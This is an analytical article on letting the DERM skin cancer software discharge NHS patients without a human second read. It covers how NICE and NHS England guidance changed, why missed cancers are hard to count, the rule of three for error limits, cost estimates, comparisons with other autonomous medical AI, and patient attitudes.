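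Deleting the results would be a poor remedy, because hospitals need them to learn which dismissals were mistakes. Telling jurors how often the software is wrong looks more promising, since Bernstein's mock jurors were more lenient when they knew its error rate. In the earlier skin cancer example, 83% of the people the software flags don't have cancer. A jury that knew this would better understand why a careful dermatologist might dismiss a flag.

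## When the machine decides without a reviewer

A hospital can also let the software discharge patients without anyone checking its decisions. Between 2024 and 2026, official advice on using DERM this way went from recommending more research to supporting a rollout across a whole NHS region, although the evidence on missed cancers changed much less.

### How NHS policy changed

In draft guidance published in August 2024, NICE asked for more research before the NHS used DERM. Hospitals could still get it through research projects or company funding, but not through their ordinary budgets. The committee worried most about missed cancer. In company data, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 95%, so the software might wrongly discharge one in 20 people with melanoma. A second read could reduce that risk, but the committee wasn't sure that DERM would then save dermatologists any time.

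In comments published in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, NHS England replied that waiting also harms patients. It wrote that up to 48% of skin cancers may be found through routine referrals, where people wait longer. It also argued that only automated AI reduces the work of first assessments, because a remote review uses the same dermatologists as a clinic appointment. A University of Birmingham team agreed with NICE that more evidence was needed, but thought researchers should collect some of it after hospitals started using the software.

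The final guidance, in May 2025, let hospitals pay for DERM from core NHS funding for three years while the company gathers evidence. The change came from a dispute about procedure. NICE explains that a resolution panel, which hears complaints that NICE broke its own rules, found that the committee had not followed the framework for early assessments. Under that framework, a committee considers whether safeguards could make a technology safe enough to use while research continues. The panel concluded that the committee would have recommended DERM if it had followed the framework. The company's sensitivity figures, 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma, were the same in both documents, but DERM's certification had changed from class IIa to class III, the highest class for a medical device.

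NHS England then issued its own advice to hospitals, in NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*:

- Consider starting with a second read, and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices".
- Keep the second read for patients with black or brown skin for the full three years.
- Get each patient's informed consent before DERM analyses their images.

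Skin Analytics dates the current wording to December 2025, when NHS England also published a toolkit for hospitals. NICE last reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. The three years end in spring 2028. In its 10-year health plan, the government expects AI triage to be standard in dermatology by 2028–29 if NICE approves, which assumes that the evidence will be favourable.

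The rollout in South East England began in autumn 2026. Stanciuc reports that it will last three years and cover another 9 million people. Skin Analytics (2026) announced it with a statement of support from Daghni Rajasingam, NHS England's chief medical officer for the region. The company expects to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first hospital appointment and to free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 appointments. NHS England recommends a second read during a starting period and a continuing second read for patients with darker skin, but the company's announcement mentions neither.

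### What a starting period can detect

NHS England asks for confidence in "implementation practices", which is narrower than confidence in the software. Skin Analytics describes the starting period as time for staff to learn to take good photographs and to recognise lesions that DERM can't assess. A few weeks of second reads would suit that purpose well, because a dermatologist would soon notice blurred images or ineligible lesions.

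A hospital would learn little about missed cancers in a few weeks. Suppose that 1 in 367 discharged patients has cancer, as in the earlier example, and that the reviewer catches 80% of those cancers. After 300 reviews, the hospital would have roughly an even chance of having found none. Greater Manchester found four in 311. Two hospitals using equally good software could therefore reach opposite conclusions by luck.

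NHS England sets no minimum number of reviews and no maximum rate of missed cancers. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests that dermatologists use a second read for "an agreed number of interactions", but gives no number either.

### Why missed cancers are hard to count

Most people whom DERM discharges never have a biopsy, so nobody knows exactly how many of them have cancer. By November 2023 the company had data on 85,955 lesions. According to NICE, only 27,747 of them, about a third, had gone through hospital assessment with a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity.

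Removing the second read makes verification bias worse. In the earlier example, DERM's apparent sensitivity rises from about 98% to 100% when nobody reviews its discharges. A hospital that monitored only this figure would see it improve after losing its main way of finding mistakes.

The company's reported sensitivity rose from 97% in the NICE papers to about 98% in the 2026 announcement. In between, some hospitals stopped using a second read, including West Middlesex in July 2025, according to Chelsea and Westminster NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (2025). The software may have improved, or fewer of its misses may have been found because those hospitals no longer had second readers.

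Hospitals and the company more often advertise how reliable a discharge is, and their figures differ partly because they describe different things:

| Who gives the figure | What DERM rules out | How often it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin Analytics, 2026 | Any skin cancer | 99.5% |
| Edge Health, 2024 | Melanoma | 99.8% |
| Chelsea and Westminster, 2025 | Melanoma | 99.96% |

Melanoma is rarer than skin cancer as a whole, so the figures for melanoma will be higher even if the software is no better at recognising it.

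The Edge Health figure comes from a report that NHS England commissioned. Digital Health's *AI could speed skin cancer diagnosis, finds NHSE report* gives 98.9% as the matching figure for dermatologists who examine patients in person. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the dermatologists' figure pools published studies, while DERM's comes from records of more than 33,000 lesions in everyday use. Taken literally, they imply that a person cleared by a dermatologist is five times as likely to have melanoma as a person cleared by DERM. But if those records count a discharge without a biopsy as correct, DERM's figure overstates the software's accuracy.

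### The rule of three

Finding no cancers doesn't mean that there are none to find. Suppose a hospital properly checks n discharged patients and they are all free of cancer. If the true share with cancer is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

If a check of 300 patients finds no cancers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of patients checked. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

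Second readers found no cancers among 1,783 discharges by version B of DERM. The upper limit depends on which of those discharges count as checked:

| Counted as checked | Patients | Upper limit | Or one in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every discharge the second reader reviewed | 1,783 | 0.17% | 594 |
| Only discharges the second reader overturned | 734 | 0.41% | 245 |

In the first row, a dermatologist's opinion of photographs counts as proof that a patient has no cancer. The second row includes only patients who went on to see a hospital dermatologist. Even that count is generous, because the hospitals discharged 270 of the 734 and an unknown number of the rest were still waiting for a result. If only 300 had a reliable final diagnosis, the limit would be 1%.

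The 0.41% applies only to patients whose lesions the second readers found suspicious. The 1,049 patients whose discharge the second readers accepted are probably at lower risk, which would make 0.41% a cautious upper limit for the whole group. This assumes the second readers could recognise the cancers DERM had missed.

Later company data suggest that the zero was either lucky or incomplete. The 99.5% in the 2026 announcement appears to be a negative predictive value. If so, one in 200 people cleared by DERM (0.5%) has skin cancer, which is above both limits in the table. Among the 12,856 cleared lesions with a final diagnosis by November 2023, 100 (0.78%) were cancers. This rate is probably too high for discharges in general, because a lesion that worries somebody is more likely to get a final diagnosis. The patients and software versions also differ. Still, anyone planning an autonomous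 service should expect some missed cancers.

At a rate of 0.5%, about 135 of every 27,000 people discharged in the South East would have cancer. Most would probably have slow-growing basal cell carcinomas, and dermatologists would have missed some of them too.

The rule also explains the exception for black and brown skin. NICE's draft says that about 3% of the lesions with a confirmed diagnosis came from people with these skin types, and that DERM missed none of their cancers. But for sensitivity, n is the number of cancers, not lesions, and skin cancer is rare in these groups. If there had been 20 cancers and DERM had flagged them all, it could still miss up to 14% of cancers in the long run.

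Keeping the second read for these patients costs little. Skin Analytics puts them at 2–4% of patients, so a hospital with 10,000 referrals would need at most 400 extra reads, costing £6,800. The reads will find very few cancers, so it will take a long time to learn from them whether DERM works equally well on darker skin, but they protect patients in the meantime. People from Black and Asian backgrounds are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles. DERM can't assess these, so they go to a dermatologist anyway.

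### Counting the patients who come back

A hospital that doesn't biopsy discharged patients can instead check whether any return with cancer in the same place. In the four-site evaluation, NIHR ARC KSS reports no sign that the second reader wrongly discharged any of the patients who came back within six months. This is reassuring about fast-growing cancers that patients notice, but it is weak evidence about other cancers.

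The second readers in that evaluation accepted about 1,340 discharges. Suppose that one in 500 of those patients had cancer and that a quarter of them returned within six months. There would be about a 50% chance of seeing no returns at all. When only a share q of the missed cancers would come back in the period, the rule of three becomes:

upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × q)

With 1,340 patients, the limit is 0.9% if q is a quarter, but q is unknown. A basal cell carcinoma may grow for years before it bothers anyone, and a patient told by letter that a lesion is harmless may wait longer than usual to see a GP. The GP must then refer the patient again, and someone must match the new diagnosis to the old photograph.

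Repeat presentations become more useful with large numbers of patients and long follow-up. If 135 of 27,000 discharged patients had cancer and a quarter of those 135 returned within six months, the South East would see about 34 cases. NICE's evidence plan lists the national cancer registry as a possible source of outcomes, and the plan for the REAL-DERM study is to follow patients through their records.

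The newest results from an autonomous skin cancer pathway have the same weakness. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented them in autumn 2026, and HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) summarises them. At two hospital sites, 8,391 patients went through the pathway, where class III software discharged benign cases without a clinician. The software is almost certainly DERM, the only skin cancer AI with that certification. It marked 37% of patients for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were discharged. The researchers describe missed cancers as rare and found no harm "within available follow-up".

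The same study has better evidence on workload. Compared with seeing everyone in person, the pathway saved an estimated 2,851 clinician hours, or about 20 minutes per patient. The biopsy rate was 26–29%, compared with 43% for in-person care. Doing fewer biopsies is good if the lesions left alone were harmless, but it also means fewer patients get a certain diagnosis.

### Evidence that could justify removal

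Before removing its reviewer, a service needs to decide how many missed cancers it will accept, because no amount of evidence will show that the number is zero. Suppose it accepts up to one missed cancer in 200 discharges (0.5%) and the true rate is one in 367. A random sample of 3,000 discharged patients would contain about eight missed cancers, giving an upper limit of 0.48%, just within the target.

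A dermatologist could examine all 3,000 patients in person, biopsy only what looks suspicious, and check the others again after some months. This would miss a few cancers, but far fewer than the present records do. The sample has to be random because the patients whose discharge a second reader overturns are not typical of those DERM sends home. The first examinations would take about a ninth of the appointments the company expects to save in the South East in one year.

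A service also needs to know how the autonomous pathway compares with the care it replaces. NICE describes two studies by Marsden and colleagues that compared DERM with dermatologists. In the first, discussed earlier, DERM found slightly fewer cancers than dermatologists working remotely. In the second, DERM found 96.0% of cancers and dermatologists seeing patients in person found 93.8%, but DERM cleared only 45.0% of the lesions that weren't cancer, against 77.4% for the dermatologists. Neither study tested whether the sensitivities were equivalent, and the second used a single dermatologist's diagnosis as the reference for lesions without a biopsy.

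In the York assessment for NICE, published in February 2026, Walton and colleagues judged DERM's accuracy promising but its effect on patient care uncertain. They estimated that the software might discharge around half of all patients without a dermatologist's assessment and would miss a small number of cancers. The hospital results above suggest that the share discharged would probably be lower once services exclude the patients and lesions DERM can't handle. They also found that DERM labelled 71.5% of benign lesions as benign, but gave the same label to about 14% of lesions that were not benign. That 14% includes precancerous lesions and other findings that a hospital would want to follow up, as well as missed cancers.

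In its evidence plan, NICE asks the company for data on DERM both with and without a clinician's review. NICE considers data on workload and on accuracy in darker skin essential, but a comparison with remote dermatologists only helpful, because it thinks the indirect evidence for that comparison is already good. It suggests comparing hospitals that use DERM with similar ones that don't, or comparing the same hospital before and after it starts using DERM. Either design could measure appointments and waiting times well, but researchers would also have to follow the people who were sent home to count missed cancers.

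The plan also recommends recording cases where DERM and clinicians disagree, and suggests tracking the rate of disagreement over time as a sign of automation bias. An autonomous service can't do this for its discharges because no clinician reviews them, so it would need a random audit.

It is also unclear how much data hospitals will contribute. NHS England says that trusts should collect data with the company. Skin Analytics tells trusts that the evidence requirements apply only to the company and that individual sites don't have to take part unless they agree to. That leaves Skin Analytics, which sells the software, in charge of finding the cancers the software misses, although NHS England has set up an independent group to advise on the data.

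### What removing the reviewer saves

The independent evaluation estimated that removing the second read would raise the return on each pound from £1.70 to £2.00 in hospitals but lower it from £1.10 to £1.00 in the community clinic.

The prices NICE lists can explain the hospital result. DERM costs £30 per referral and a second read costs £17. In Birmingham, 41% of the patients DERM assessed needed a second read, which adds an average of £7 per patient. Dropping the second read therefore cuts the average cost from £37 to £30. If the savings stayed the same, a return of £1.70 would rise to about £2.10. Hospitals have other costs, such as photography, which would make the gain smaller. Dropping the second read also avoids appointments for patients whose discharge the second reader would have overturned.

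The fall in the community clinic's return is stranger, and the evaluators' summary doesn't explain it. Dropping a paid review cuts costs, so the return can fall only if the estimated benefits fall by a larger proportion. A second reader who can only send patients on doesn't save any appointments, so the lost benefit would have to come from something else, such as finding a cancer before it becomes expensive to treat. The clinic had 537 patients, so one or two cases could affect the estimate. Rounding may also exaggerate the change, as a drop from £1.06 to £1.04 would round to the same figures. The fall isn't good evidence that community clinics need a second reader more than hospitals do.

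The same evaluation estimated that remote dermatology without DERM could return £2.50 per pound spent, or £3.70 at well-established sites. Both are higher than DERM's return, with or without a second read. The evaluators warn that their comparison data came disproportionately from the best remote services, which probably inflated the return. Even so, a hospital that still sees every patient in person might gain more from starting remote assessment than from removing a second reader.

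Other estimates vary widely. In a leaflet, Skin Analytics cites a Leicester pilot that returned £1.05 per pound spent and attributes part of the poor result to the cost of the second read. In a 2024 report, Edge Health estimated that AI could return up to £2.30. Walton and colleagues found no published study of DERM's cost-effectiveness and several problems with Skin Analytics' unpublished economic model.

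The benefit of the saved time depends on who gets the appointments. On the earlier estimates, dropping the second read frees about 900 appointments but means missing 12 cancers at the four-site evaluation's rate, or 45 at Greater Manchester's. If hospitals gave those appointments to people on the routine list, at least 1.3% of them would need to have cancer for the number found sooner to match the 12 missed, or 5% to match the 45.

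The rate on the routine list may well be higher than that. Combining NHS England's 48% with NICE's figures for referrals implies that about 8% of routine patients have skin cancer. The estimate is rough because the two sources may count cancers differently, and many of the routine cases will be basal cell carcinomas. An earlier appointment also only brings a diagnosis forward, while a wrongly discharged patient may wait much longer for one. But the estimate supports NHS England's point that a second read can disadvantage other patients. The gain would shrink if the freed appointments went to people whom DERM had just moved off the urgent list. NICE's clinical experts feared this, because many of those people still need treatment for a condition that isn't cancer.

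### Eyes, chest X-rays and prescriptions

Autonomous systems in other fields differ in what they may decide alone and in how a patient reaches a human:

| System | Takes effect without a clinician | Route to a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DERM | Discharge from the urgent pathway | DERM flags or can't assess a lesion, or the patient returns to a GP |
| IDx-DR, diabetic eye disease | A negative test result | A positive result or unusable photographs |
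| ChestLink, chest X-rays | A "normal" report | The software isn't confident that the X-ray is normal |
| Doctronic, prescriptions in Utah | Renewal of an existing prescription | The AI is unsure whether renewal is safe |

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018. In its main trial, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) compared the software's results for 819 people with diabetes against expert readings of more detailed eye images. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Extra photographs do no harm, so everyone could have the reference test, including the people the software cleared. This avoided the verification bias that affects the skin cancer data. Patients with a negative result are also due another test in a year, which gives the service a second chance to find disease the software missed, whereas patients discharged by DERM have no repeat test scheduled.

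A referral to a human helps only if the patient goes. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been tested, compared with 22% of the referral group. But only 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist.

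ChestLink reports only on X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran it on 1,529 past X-rays from Danish hospitals. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding, so about one in 13 of its clearances would have been wrong. However, the radiologists' original reports had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays. The strict threshold keeps serious mistakes rare, but it also means the software removes less than a tenth of the reading.

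Utah's arrangement with the company Doctronic, announced in January 2026, has the clearest rule for ending human review. Physicians check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of medicine, and the AI can then renew prescriptions in that class without review. If all 250 were free of errors, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 1.2%. An AI that made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 100 would have about an 8% chance of completing 250 renewals without one. The review also shows only that a physician agreed with the renewal, not that the patient came to no harm.

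NHS breast screening is introducing AI more cautiously. NHS England announced that in the EDITH trial "every scan will still be seen by a specialist", so the software can replace one reader but not both.

Phone apps are at the opposite extreme, because they can reassure people who are not in any medical pathway. IBTimes Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* describes a December 2026 study of ten apps. The apps recognised between 42% and 96% of cancerous and precancerous lesions, and one missed all 20 melanomas. Two met the researchers' target for catching dangerous lesions, but only by flagging nearly every photograph. These results don't apply to DERM, which is a different product with trained photographers and rules about which lesions to exclude, but they do show that we can infer little about a product's safety from the word "autonomous".

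### What patients want

Patients answer differently when asked about AI in general, AI checked by a doctor or AI alone. In the survey for the four-site evaluation, where patients had a second reader, 85% rated the service good or very good and 13% were uncomfortable about AI helping to determine their diagnosis. Walton and colleagues found "substantial resistance" among patients and clinicians to AI used without any assessment by a dermatologist. The lay members of NICE's committee also preferred an examination in person and worried that people discharged by AI alone wouldn't trust the result and would go back to their GP.

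Yet when Lucy Thomas and colleagues asked real patients to consent to an autonomous decision, 86% agreed. Some may have wanted the fastest answer, since 67% in the earlier survey saw the value of AI in speeding up an appointment. People may also object to an idea in a questionnaire but accept it in a clinic where staff explain it. Their consent doesn't prove that they would prefer AI to a dermatologist who was available just as soon.

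The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs chose between hypothetical skin cancer tools that differed in accuracy, cost, setting and other features. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and even more to GPs than to patients. Participants also preferred a tool that a clinician uses in a GP surgery to one they would use alone at home, partly because they could then talk to someone about the result. The experiment covered only GP surgeries and home use, so it doesn't directly measure how people feel about a hospital discharge by DERM.

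These views support letting every patient request a human review of an AI result, even where humans don't routinely check every result. The 14% who refused an autonomous decision need that option from the start. Others may agree to an AI decision but want a review once they hear it. A patient who asks for a review may also have information that the software lacked, such as that the lesion has started to bleed.

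If 5% of 27,000 discharged patients asked for a second read at £17 each, the bill would be about £23,000 a year, compared with £459,000 for reading every case. Second reads only on request would be a weaker safeguard, because people who trust the letter, can't see the lesion or struggle with English are less likely to ask.

People discharged by DERM are currently advised to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes or worries them. For most, that means starting again with a GP. DERM could then clear the same lesion again, unless the hospital sends them straight to a dermatologist.
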